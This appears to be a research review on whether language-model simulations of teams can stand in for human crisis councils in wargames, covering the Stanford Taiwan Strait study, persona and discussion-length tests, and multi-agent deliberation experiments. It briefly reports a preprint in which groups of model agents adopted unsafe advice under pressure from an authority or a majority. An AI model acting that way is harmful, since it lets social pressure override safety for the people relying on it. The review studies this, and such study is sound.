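The laboratory contest in *Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) gives more direct evidence about levels. Two sides choose between a fixed payment and a fight over a prize. In a fight, each side spends money, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a side that spends 60 against 40 wins 60% of the time. Both sides lose what they spend, so fighting wastes money.

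Ke and colleagues designed the game so that a player earns the same on average from fighting alone or in a pair. A lone player competes for a prize of 200. The best strategy for both sides is to spend 50, which gives each an even chance and an average profit of 200 × ½ − 50 = 50. A pair competes for 400, splits the prize and the cost equally, and should spend 100 in total. Each member then has an even chance of 200 and pays 50, so the average profit is again 50. The peaceful payment was slightly higher, so players who cared only about money would never fight, alone or in a pair.

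Players were more likely to choose conflict when they would fight in a pair. The effect was strongest in two-against-one contests and when partners could choose to stay together from one round to the next. Ke and colleagues attribute it to a non-monetary satisfaction from fighting alongside others, and to pairs overestimating their strength against a single opponent.

Two features make this a cleaner test than most of how groups and individuals differ. First, the two partners chose separately, and a coin flip decided if they disagreed. If each chooses to fight with probability p, the pair does so with probability p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p), which equals p, so this rule can't explain a difference between pairs and individuals. Second, a coin flip also settled disagreements between the two sides over whether to fight, so a player's best choice never depended on guessing the opponent's. This removes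 the fear of being attacked first, which Wildschut and colleagues thought made groups competitive.

Partners didn't discuss the choice beforehand, however, so the extra conflict came from belonging to a pair rather than from deliberation. If something similar happens in a crisis game, human players who sit down as a team may be more willing to fight than they would be alone, even before anyone speaks. Their private answers at that point would already differ from those they would give alone. The experiments by Bauer and colleagues on destroying other people's money also found a difference in level. Neither study used a security scenario, and a fight over a few dollars doesn't cause the dread that might hold back a team deciding whether to launch missiles.

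Research on nuclear choices still relies heavily on questioning people individually. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which several psychological mechanisms raised support for nuclear strikes. One is psychic numbing, in which each additional death moves people less as the death toll grows. If Kertzer and colleagues' finding extends to this bias, a council will be about as vulnerable to it as a single respondent. Even so, the share of respondents who support a strike is a poor guide to the share of councils that would order one, because it doesn't account for a council's discussion or decision rule.

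## The view that a model can stand in for a team by writing its discussion

Researchers don't yet know whether discussion generally makes human players bolder, calmer or neither. One way to avoid the question is to have the model write a discussion among the members of a council and then fill in the council's answer. People and model both produce a conversation before a decision, so the two appear comparable.

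The idea has a reasonable basis. A language model writes its text piece by piece, and everything already written affects what it writes next, so a discussion it writes before answering affects its decision, much as a human team's discussion affects its vote. Models have also learned from vast amounts of writing in which people argue, hesitate and change their minds. And a simulated team costs far less than a real one, so researchers could run many simulated games for every game with experts.

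Lamparth and colleagues built their Stanford comparison around this method, and it is still the most direct test of it.

### The Stanford game

The 214 experts in 48 teams mentioned earlier come from the current version of the study. The version that Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024 had 107 experts.

The game is set in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and one has fired light weapons at an American helicopter, with no reported damage. The carrier group has a new defence system that uses AI to pick targets and can fire by itself. The players act as deputies to cabinet members and advise the president on whether to use the system and when the ships may shoot. They can choose any combination of seven orders, from holding fire at all costs to firing at any Chinese vessel that comes close. On the second move, they learn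 that the system has opened fire on the militia and caused heavy casualties. They then choose any combination of 14 responses, from diplomacy to invasion.

Three details vary at random, giving eight versions of the game. The system has correctly assessed either 70–85% or 95–99% of threats in testing, its crew has had either basic or thorough training, and after the shooting China either moves to take control of the air and sea around Taiwan or calls for calm. Lamparth and colleagues ran each version with ten simulated teams of six, or 80 games per model set-up.

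In each simulated game, one model received the briefing that the human teams had seen, along with descriptions of six players. Lamparth and colleagues based these descriptions on the real players' survey answers about their age, gender, education and profession. The prompt told the model to write a conversation about the questions on the form without answering them, and the model filled in the form afterward. In the main comparisons, the conversation ran to about 1,050 words per move, which is roughly seven minutes of talk at a normal pace, or little more than a minute per player.

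### How closely the models matched the experts

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often human teams and simulated teams chose each of the 21 actions on the two menus. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A perfect imitation would have matched on about 20, because a test at the usual 95% level wrongly shows a difference about one time in 20.

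The standard for a match is loose. With 48 human decisions and 80 simulated ones, an action that half the human teams and 35% of the simulated teams chose would count as a match. Lamparth and colleagues also found that the models' answers overlapped considerably with the human ones when they plotted both alongside random answers. But a random player orders an invasion half the time, so nearly any sensible player's answers would be closer to the human ones.

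Surprisingly, GPT-3.5, the oldest and least capable of the three models, matched the experts on the most actions. It also fired at Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than either of the others, and activated the civilian reserve or a draft 52 points more often than GPT-4 and 59 points more often than GPT-4o. Researchers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will simulate a team more faithfully.

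The human sample also grew after the first version of the paper, which had 21 teams. In that version, GPT-3.5 matched the teams on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. Adding teams makes small differences easier to detect, so the number of matches should have fallen if nothing else had changed. It rose, which suggests that the later teams played more like the models than the first 21 did, or that the simulations changed between versions.

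### What a longer discussion changed

Lamparth and colleagues' aggressiveness score classes four of the seven first-move orders as aggressive, namely firing at nearby Chinese vessels and the three ways of controlling the ships' weapons. The other three, all versions of holding fire, are classed as de-escalatory. Across both moves, 16 of the 21 actions count as aggressive. A team that tells its ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and lets the AI pick targets for a human to shoot at, scores 1 − 1 = 0 on the first move.

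The list's "aggressive" label for leaving both targeting and firing to people is doubtful, because the first version of the paper describes the same choice, not using the AI weapon, as passive. A team that switches from full human control to letting the AI fire by itself keeps the same score, so the score can fail to reflect the most important step in this scenario.

Lamparth and colleagues suspected that a model might settle on its actions first and then write a conversation to fit them. To find out, they varied the length of the conversation in blocks of about 350 words, starting from none, in which case the model simply stated the team's choices. If the conversation were only decoration, writing one should not have changed the choices. It did change them, as noted earlier:

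| Model | Aggressiveness score with a written discussion | Number of actions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rose, closer to the human teams | Rose, further from the human teams |
| GPT-4 | Rose, closer to the human teams | Rose, further from the human teams |
| GPT-4o | Rose, and tended to pass the human teams | Rose, further from the human teams |

The first version of the paper tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Writing a discussion made both models' aggressiveness more like that of humans, which seemed to support the method, but GPT-4o, tested later, did not follow this pattern.

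All three scores moved in the same direction, which is enough to explain why two of them got closer to the experts' scores. Suppose human teams score 4 and writing a discussion adds 1.2 to any model's score. A model that scored 2 would rise to 3.2, closer to the human score, while a model that scored 3.8 would rise to 5, further from it. Any procedure that raised aggressiveness would produce this result, whether or not it resembled human deliberation.

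The study also has no experts who decided alone, so it can't show whether discussion made the human teams more or less aggressive. If discussion restrained the experts, then the discussions the models wrote pushed them in the opposite direction, even where the final scores were close. The error from comparing teams with teams, worked out earlier, would then be larger than the error from comparing a lone model with a team.

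### Other reasons why more text might mean more force

The effect may have little to do with the text being a discussion. A model asked for 1,050 words of analysis in the voice of a single adviser might also have chosen more actions and more aggressive ones. Lamparth and colleagues' test compares discussion with no discussion, so it can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of writing a long analysis of any kind.

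A long conversation may also affect a model's choices by repeating parts of the briefing. The president's instructions in the game list three priorities, in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without this list. With it, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, GPT-4 chose each of two hold-fire orders 24 points less often, and GPT-4o chose one of those orders 10 points less often. The list made the models more willing to fire even though it warned against escalation, presumably because protecting lives came first. The speakers in the published samples repeatedly mention the safety of their crews, which may have much the same effect as emphasizing the first priority.

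Goals mattered even more in a small exercise at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis. The states avoided war when the players set their own aims, and again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use came only after League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each set-up only a few times and say they can't separate the effect of goals from other features of their design. Still, a written discussion that turns a vague aim into a definite one could change a model's choices in the same way.

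Part of the rise in the score may come from the longer lists discussed earlier. An extra response picked at random adds an average of 0.71 to the score on the second move, but an extra order on the first move adds only 0.14. Random additions would make every action more common, but in the first version of the paper, three first-move choices became rarer as the conversation grew longer: holding fire at all costs, holding fire without the president's approval, and not using the AI weapon. The discussions therefore changed which orders the models chose as well as how many.

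The most restrained orders may have been chosen less often because they are hard to combine with others. A team can order its ships to hold fire unless fired upon, let the AI pick targets, and add cyber operations and economic punishment on the next move without contradicting itself. Holding fire at all costs rules out nearly everything else. If a model writes a conversation in which each speaker proposes something and the chair collects whatever fits together, the most restrained options will drop out and the list will grow, even if no speaker wants to use force.

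One of the GPT-4 samples that Lamparth and colleagues print follows this pattern. The deputy secretary of defence wants the ships free to return fire, with the AI choosing targets for human approval. The deputy secretary of state wants the president to approve any engagement. The theatre commander recommends all three orders together, and the chair adopts them. Only the vice chairman's proposal to let the AI fire by itself is left out. Nobody asks how a ship could return fire at once and also wait for the president's approval. A human team would probably have had to resolve that conflict, which would have shortened the list of orders.

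### Speakers who agree

Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated discussions as having a "farcical harmony". In the samples they examined, almost every player speaks exactly once. Each briefly states a preferred option, with an argument for or against it, and rarely refers to what the others said except to agree. Speakers differ only on the accuracy of the AI weapon. The harmony remained when Lamparth and colleagues tried prompts stressing that the players must discuss the matter to reach agreement, or that they should disagree more.

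When a simulated speaker does dissent, the dissent tends to last one sentence. In a GPT-4 sample, the deputy secretary of state prefers to hold fire at all costs, but he grants that this may not be practical and supports the majority before anyone has argued with him. In a real team, that member might have held out for ten minutes, won a concession or persuaded the commander, and so affected the final decision.

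The conversation and the decision don't always agree either. In one GPT-3.5 sample, the chair ends by proposing that the AI pick targets for people to shoot at and that other weapons stay under full human control. The model then filled in the form with full human control and an order to hold fire unless fired upon. The hold-fire order had support earlier in the conversation, but it was not in the chair's proposal. A team of people could make the same mistake, though someone who had sat through the discussion would probably notice.

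A likely reason for the harmony is that one writer controls every speaker. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Is this the real life?* with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. They simulated conversations between two characters with private goals, such as selling a chair for $100 or buying it for $80. In one arrangement, a single model knew both goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, a separate copy of the model played each character and knew only that character's goal. The bargaining ended in a sale 94% of the time when one model wrote both parts and 30% when two copies negotiated.

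Shared knowledge explains part of this difference. In a task where two strangers at a party try to discover a mutual friend, the single writer already knew the answer, and the friend's name first came up about 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate copies. When Zhou and colleagues told each copy the other's private goal, the copies did as well as the single writer in the friend-finding task, but in bargaining they still did significantly worse at reaching the characters' goals. Writing the whole exchange seems to favour agreement even apart from what the writer knows, perhaps because of a habit of bringing stories to a satisfactory end.

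When one model writes a team's whole discussion in a wargame, it removes most of the ways in which discussion is supposed to change a human decision. Members of a real team can persuade each other because one knows something that another doesn't. In the Stanford simulations, the model that wrote the military commander's lines also had all the information behind the economic arguments, so the speakers had nothing to learn from each other. Social comparison requires members to be surprised by how firm the others are, which can't happen when one model invents all six positions. The arithmetic of voting doesn't apply either, because it assumes that members make up their minds separately, and the six speakers are parts of a single answer.

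A more lifelike conversation would not necessarily fix this. In *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, paid workers read four consecutive remarks and judged whether they came from a real meeting or a simulated one. They correctly identified the simulated excerpts only 44.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But four remarks are too few to show whether anyone in the meeting changed their mind, and a transcript can sound right throughout without reaching the decision the real participants would have made. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that human judges rated the single writer's conversations as more natural than those between separate copies, although the single writer had given its characters an unrealistic advantage.

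### Pacifists and sociopaths

If a simulated team stands in for a human one, changing its members should change its decisions. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between the decisions of simulated teams with different mixes of age, gender and professional background. The choices on both moves still did not differ significantly when the prompt described every player as a strict pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath.

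With 80 games in each condition, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points on an action that teams chose half the time, so the descriptions may have had some effect. But a council of real pacifists would surely differ from a council of sociopaths by more than that on an order to open fire. Jost and colleagues found a clear association between advisers' hawkishness and conflict even among the far narrower range of people who advise American presidents.

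The models responded to the president's priorities, as described above, so they were not ignoring the prompt altogether. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), which reviews research on such descriptions, or personas, reports that the way a task is narrated explains several times more of the variation in models' behaviour than the persona does, and that the personas whose effects carry over from one task to another are those whose words correspond to actions. By that standard "strict pacifist" should have worked, because it points directly to the order to hold fire at all costs. Perhaps the job titles had more influence. The speakers in the published samples are identified by office and argue accordingly, with the diplomat urging diplomacy and the commander asking for flexibility. A persona mentioned once, before a long military briefing, may do little to counter the influence of those titles.

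Other evidence on personas is mixed. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, instructions to play aggressively or cautiously had weak and unreliable effects. When told to play safely, one model, Haiku, captured an opponent's piece instead of making a safe move 88% of the time, up from 66%. But *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that some persona traits significantly changed the positions models took on moral dilemmas and the outcome of their debates. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on everyday and professional judgements. In all three models, the persona's professional group was strongly associated with how much priority a simulated person gave to reviewing clinical screenings.

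Current models may therefore respond to personas where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not, at least outside military tasks. That would make a simulated team more varied without making it accurate. For example, a model might have every general call for air strikes and every diplomat call for talks, although the views of real generals and diplomats overlap a great deal.

Lamparth and colleagues gave their simulated teams the same mix of backgrounds as the experts, but with these models the matching made no detectable difference. Because the models are insensitive to personas, a simulated team can't show what a particular team would do, or how much human teams would vary if different officials played, though it might still come close to the average human team.

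### Newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. Lamparth and colleagues judged GPT-4's discussions better than GPT-3.5's and expected further improvement. No published study appears to have repeated their test of discussion length, or their test with pacifists and sociopaths, on models released in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a paper on how a prompt's language affects nuclear advice, still cited the Stanford study for the comparison with national security experts.

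The closest newer comparison with people leaves out the written discussion. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from simulations in which groups of American graduate students played countries or organizations in four crises: in the Arctic, over Taiwan, in the Middle East and after a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Solopova and colleagues then gave the same material to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. One prompt asked a single model to act as a think-tank analyst and choose for every country at once.

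In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, they matched 16% to 33% of the time. Picking at random from three to six options would give a match 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement is about the same as chance.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. Their design allows two simpler explanations. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt the model had to choose its actions for both rounds in one reply, before it could know those results. The rounds also cover different crises. The wildfire, where models and students agreed most, lasted only one round, so its absence from the second would lower average agreement even if nothing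 else changed.

The study also doesn't measure how often two groups of students playing the same country would agree. Its 63 first-round choices came from about 21 groups, each playing a different country or organization. A model that matches a group's choices 54% of the time does as well as could be expected if two such groups would agree only half the time, but poorly if they would agree 90% of the time.

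The models' explanations in this study are another reason not to infer restrained play from calm discussion. About a third of them relied mainly on arguments about stability and de-escalation, more than on any other kind. Yet the severity of the chosen actions rose significantly between rounds for all six models. Severity rose for the students too, and the second-round options may have been harsher, so the increase alone doesn't show that the models were aggressive. But a researcher who judged a simulated council by the tone of its discussion would have expected restraint.

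### A council as a set of weights

Another way to have one model represent a government is to describe how much influence each part of the government has. The National Security Institute at George Mason University tried this in a November 2025 wargame about a Russian drilling platform that anchors in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports the results. Fifteen defence attachés and other officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and a standard version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia.

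The prompt gave weights to several Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic backlash grew. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. On each turn, ChatGPT had to return one national decision, a rationale of two or three sentences, and a one-line summary of each institution's position, which the prompt called an "Internal Debate Snapshot".

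Like the social decision schemes described earlier, this design drops the conversation and keeps only a decision rule. Its advantage is that a reader can see the rule. It also shows why the adjustments did so little. Suppose, using invented weights, that the regime has 0.4 and the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the security services have 0.2 each. The regime and the foreign ministry want to apply pressure short of force, which gives that course 0.6. The other two want to seize a Norwegian ship, which gives that course 0.4. After NATO fires a shot, the second course rises to 0.5, still below 0.6. Two such shocks would produce a tie. Wolfe reports that the real adjustments didn't produce meaningfully different behaviour from turn to turn.

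Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found ChatGPT's Russia logical and measured. It sent armed coast guard vessels, cut energy exports, staged media footage and protested at the United Nations, but never made a direct nuclear threat. The experts thought the real Kremlin would be more volatile and more willing to risk a clash to make its opponent back down. They also noticed that every part of the simulated state worked together smoothly, without the delays, corruption and distorted reports that hamper real Russian operations. The councils in the Stanford simulations worked together just as smoothly, although the George Mason game used weights and the Stanford simulations used dialogue.

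Wolfe attributes the restraint partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to a tendency of language models to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. The game can't show how much each contributed, because the institute didn't run it without the penalty or with people playing Russia. It is also unclear whether the simulated institutions influenced the model's decisions. Wolfe notes that the rationales mostly described what a move achieved, not why ChatGPT chose it over the alternatives, so the one-line debates could be summaries of decisions the model would have made anyway.

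The two sides also decided under different rules. The attachés had 30 minutes per turn to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance took no action, although individual countries still could. ChatGPT had to produce a decision every turn. A deadlock among the attachés would therefore count as restraint by NATO, while an equally divided Russian government would still have to act.

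## Whether groups of models shift as human groups do

Multi-agent discussion, which gives each council member a separate copy of the model, might avoid the easy agreement that occurs when one model writes the whole conversation.

Supporters and critics of using a team of model copies disagree about how the copies influence each other. A team of models fixes the comparison with a human team only if discussion shifts both equally. Models learned to write from human arguments, so their groups might well shift as human groups do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they sometimes do, though often for different reasons, and that on some measures they don't shift at all or shift the other way. Most of these experiments used moral dilemmas, puzzles or games of risk rather than crises.

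### Approval of harm

Human groups are more willing than individuals to approve of harming one person to save several. Psychologists call this the utilitarian boost, after utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best total result. It matters for crisis games because advisers often defend a strike as a small harm that prevents a larger one.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same shift in six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which write out their working at length before answering. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable an act in a dilemma was. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgement.

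All six models were more approving of direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, when they had discussed it in a group. Across the models, group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. A model that gave such an act at least 5 out of 7 in 30% of its solo answers would do so in about 44% of its answers in a group. Gemma 3 shifted most, and GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, did not change significantly. Some of the shift may come from repetition, since each group member argued its case for six rounds. Brauer and colleagues found that people's views become more extreme when they repeat them.

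Human groups seem to shift because they give more weight to consequences than individuals do. Marta Rokosz and colleagues measured how much consequences, moral rules and a preference for doing nothing each influenced moral judgement, and found that groups differed from individuals only in the weight they gave to consequences. When Keshmirian and colleagues applied the same method to models, the pooled results looked similar, but the models differed from one another. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a rule when doing so had better consequences, while Qwen3 became more likely to break rules in general.

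These differences between models are less certain than the shift itself. The result for GPT-4.1 barely reaches significance, and the study made enough comparisons for one or two to do so by chance. The paper also reports that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but most of its impartiality estimates for individual models are negative.

If the reasons do differ, a team of models can match a human team in one scenario and miss badly in the next, as in these invented approval rates for two strikes:

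| Who decides | Strike that saves more lives than it takes | Strike that takes more lives than it saves |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one model | 30% | 30% |
| Human team that weighs consequences more | 45% | 20% |
| Model team that weighs rules less | 45% | 45% |

In the second scenario, the model team looks 25 points more aggressive than the human team, although a single model and a single person behave identically. A researcher who ran only the first scenario would conclude that multi-agent discussion had made the model and human results comparable.

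### Risk taken in pairs

Few studies test people alone, people together, a model alone and copies of the model together on the same task. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests all four in a game of risk. Players chose one of nine positions in a field. Positions further forward offered a larger reward but a greater chance of capture by a predator, and capture brought a fixed loss. Each player made 120 choices alone and then 60 with a partner. Partners predicted each other's choice and chose separately, and the pair foraged at the midpoint of their two choices.

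The human results come from 764 people. The model was Llama 3.3, which played with no instructions about its character in 100 cases and with a cautious, neutral or bold persona in 800. The table gives the average position chosen, where a higher number means more risk:

| Player | Alone | In a pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 4.85 | −0.09 |
| Llama without a persona | 4.26 | 4.01 | −0.25 |
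| Llama with personas | 5.48 | 5.63 | +0.15 |

Without a persona, a lone Llama was 0.68 of a step more cautious than a lone person. Comparing the lone model with human pairs instead gives a gap of 0.59, an error of 0.09, and comparing model pairs with human pairs gives 0.84, an error of 0.16. With personas, the corresponding errors are 0.09 and 0.24. In both cases, using model pairs made the error larger.

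These differences are small on a nine-step scale, and they come from a single model. The partners exchanged no arguments, so the game tests only how people and models respond to learning each other's choices.

People and agents differed more in how partners adjusted to each other than in their averages. In both groups, the cautious and bold partners moved toward each other, but the bold partner moved more among people and the cautious partner moved more among agents. People also responded about five times as strongly as agents to their distance from their partner. They reciprocated their partner's latest move, while Okada and colleagues detected no such reciprocity among agents. A human pair that disagrees about risk therefore tends to settle nearer its cautious member's view than a pair of these agents does.

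Polarization did not appear either. Two agents with bold personas averaged 6.93 together, against 7.18 for bold agents alone. A cautious agent and a neutral one averaged 4.14 together, against about 3.78 for such agents alone. Bold pairs were therefore milder and cautious pairs bolder than the same kinds of agents alone, whereas polarization would have pushed both further from the middle. This may be because a persona's influence fades over a long run of trials, whoever the partner is.

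Human deliberation often depends on the stakes, but model groups may not respond to them much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had models play a game in which members give up their own money to protect the group from a shared loss. Most models contributed roughly a fair share whatever the risk of that loss, even when that risk was zero. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. If a council of models behaved the same way, discussion would affect its choices about equally in a minor incident and a grave one.

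### Opinions that stay near the middle

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested polarization more directly by adapting the French experiment of Moscovici and Zavalloni. They gave four agents starting opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 (an average of +1.5) on a scale from −3 to +3 and had them discuss a question until they agreed. Each agent then gave its own rating again. If the group had polarized, its average would have risen.

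The group average fell by a mean of 0.09 points across 24 runs on three models, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points and a 95% interval from about −0.31 to +0.13. An upward shift of more than about an eighth of a point is therefore unlikely in this set-up. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average lay between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents compromised.

Liu and colleagues then tested five sentences by adding one at a time to every agent's description. Only one had a reliable effect in the predicted direction. It said that the agent would rather not be the one holding the group up, and it lowered the shift by 0.23 points. Another, which said that the agent would rather say what it thinks than land in the middle, raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 per run to 6.2 but did not reliably move opinions.

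Two features of the design made polarization less likely. The four members took an average of 2.5 speaking turns between them, so in a typical run at least one apparently said nothing before the group agreed. No agent started on the negative side, so there was also no minority to win over. Lamm and colleagues had found that human groups become more extreme mainly when members start on both sides of an issue, with a majority on one. The experiment is good evidence that model groups don't polarize automatically, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't polarize in a council where four members want a blockade and one wants talks.

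### Groups that nearly always agree

Human teams often finish a discussion still divided. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested whether model groups do the same by replaying 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle, in which players choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent per participant, gave it the answer that person had given before the discussion as its own belief, and let the agents talk. Since each model group began with the same split of opinion as its human group, any difference in how they ended came from the discussion or from the models.

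Measuring human agreement is harder than it sounds. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the share of human groups in full agreement ranges from 24% to 57% depending on how a researcher treats them. Only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke:

| Group | Reached full agreement |
|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Model answering in ordinary chat mode | 85.2% |
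| Same model in reasoning mode | 95.6% |

The agents agreed just as readily when Shao no longer ended the discussions early. They also agreed when he replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words to keep the models from recognizing a famous puzzle. With the neutral words, 98.7% of groups in reasoning mode agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

In a crisis game, teams that agree more easily can look more aggressive. Suppose teams that reach agreement choose to escalate 40% of the time, and teams that don't agree leave things as they are. If teams agreed as often as Shao's groups did, human teams would escalate in about 20% of games, chat-mode teams in 34% and reasoning-mode teams in 38%. The models would look 14 to 18 percentage points more aggressive only because they agree more often. In a game that opens during a war, they could instead look less aggressive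 than human teams.

Agreement is also dangerous when a group is under pressure to make a bad choice. The preprint *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of five DeepSeek agents never adopted unsafe advice after a neutral debate, but did so in 86% of cases under pressure from an authority figure and in every case under pressure from a majority.

The structure of a group can affect its decisions even when no member has instructions to push the group. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, studied escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course because of what one has already spent. This differs from escalating a crisis, though a government can do both at once, as the United States did in Vietnam. OpenAI's o4-mini played a finance executive who had backed one of two company divisions and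 later had $20 million more to divide between them. When its chosen division had done badly, the model, deciding alone, gave it an average of $4.65 million. People in the original experiment tended to invest more instead.

Barkett and colleagues then let two copies exchange three rounds of messages. When one copy was the boss and the other only advised, 46.2% of runs ended in further commitment to the failing division, compared with 99.2% when the two decided together as equals. The result fits Wallach and colleagues' suspicion that groups of equals take more risk than groups with a hierarchy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper reports average dollars for solo runs and a share of runs for pairs, so the two can't be compared directly. Its overall average allocation also can't be the average of the figures it gives for the two kinds of pair.

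### Biases that a single model lacks

Groups of models can reverse the preference their members already hold, whereas majority rule only exaggerates it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had copies of a model play a naming game. On each turn, two agents each chose one of two words. They gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't, and each agent remembered its recent encounters. The researchers measured how a model responds to each possible memory, then used those responses to simulate groups of many sizes.

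In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preference. In other cases, single agents had no preference but groups nearly always settled on the same word, or groups settled on the word single agents disliked. Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when it chose alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and beyond a certain size every group of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the word pair.

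A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it reacts to a mismatch. For example, agents might start with one word 60% of the time but drop it after a single failure, while keeping the other through several. After enough encounters, most agents will be using the other word. The same could happen in a council whose members prefer a blockade at first but abandon it more easily than a strike when a colleague objects.

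The naming game rewards agreement for its own sake and involves no arguments, so it is weak evidence of which way a crisis team would move. It does show that researchers can't run one model alone, apply a voting rule to its answers and assume that a group of copies would reach the same result by talking. The direction also varied by model. GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his" over "her", while Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", although single agents had nearly identical tendencies.

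### Why copies of a model differ from colleagues

Persuasive arguments can polarize a group only if its members know different things. Copies of one model with the same briefing have read the same things, so any argument one copy makes was available to the others. Discussion can still bring up a point that chance left out of one copy's answer, but such points run out quickly. Giving each agent a different part of the briefing would bring in new arguments, and so would using different models. Mixed teams have their own problems, though. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in a competitive game, bolder models gained when conservative ones withdrew, and the conservative ones lost influence.

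Training also makes chat models agreeable. Developers tune them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. An agent in a group receives its colleagues' messages much as it would a user's, so it may treat an objection as a request to change its mind. In Shao's replays, agents in chat mode kept their initial belief in only 34.6% of their final answers. But compliance can help. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), which used the party game Werewolf, compliant models had a steadier advantage in cooperation, and being more persuasive didn't significantly improve a group's results.

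An officer who backs down in a meeting has to face the same colleagues the next day, and an adviser whose plan fails may lose his job, but models have no such reputation to protect. Okada and colleagues asked players to divide the credit or blame after each round. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the difference was less than half as large among agents. The riskier partner also took more of the blame after a capture, especially among people. People who gave more weight to their partner when choosing also shared blame more fairly, but among agents that link disappeared after controlling for the distance between the partners. If people take more risk in groups because they share the blame, these agents have less reason to do so.

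Small changes in wording can matter as much as the discussion. In Liu and colleagues' polarization test, one wording of the agents' profiles produced a shift of −0.44, compared with the average of −0.09. In another of their simulations, four agents decided how much to pay into a common fund. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence saying that the agent dislikes ending up with less than others, and half changed the contribution rate in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Human groups also respond to framing, such as lives lost rather than lives saved, but those descriptions emphasize different things, while the 26 versions were meant to say the same thing. A deliberation effect measured with one prompt could therefore have the wrong sign for models in general.

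### Whether written reasoning counts as discussion

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning often includes several options and objections to the first idea. If this amounts to an internal debate, a single reasoning model already resembles a team, and comparing it with a human team would be fairer than comparing an older model with one.

Shao's experiment tests this indirectly by running the same groups with the agents' messages visible to each other and with them hidden. In chat mode, full agreement rose from 31% with messages hidden to 87% with them visible, so discussion produced most of the agreement. In reasoning mode, full agreement was already 91% with messages hidden and rose only to 100% with them visible, so reasoning produced nearly all of it without discussion.

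However, it did this without anything like a debate between different people. The agents started with the different beliefs of real participants, but in reasoning mode they kept those beliefs in only 17.1% of their final answers. Each agent worked through the puzzle again and reached the same answer as the other copies. Reaching the same answer is often useful on a puzzle with a correct solution, but on the reworded cards it led most groups to the same mistake.

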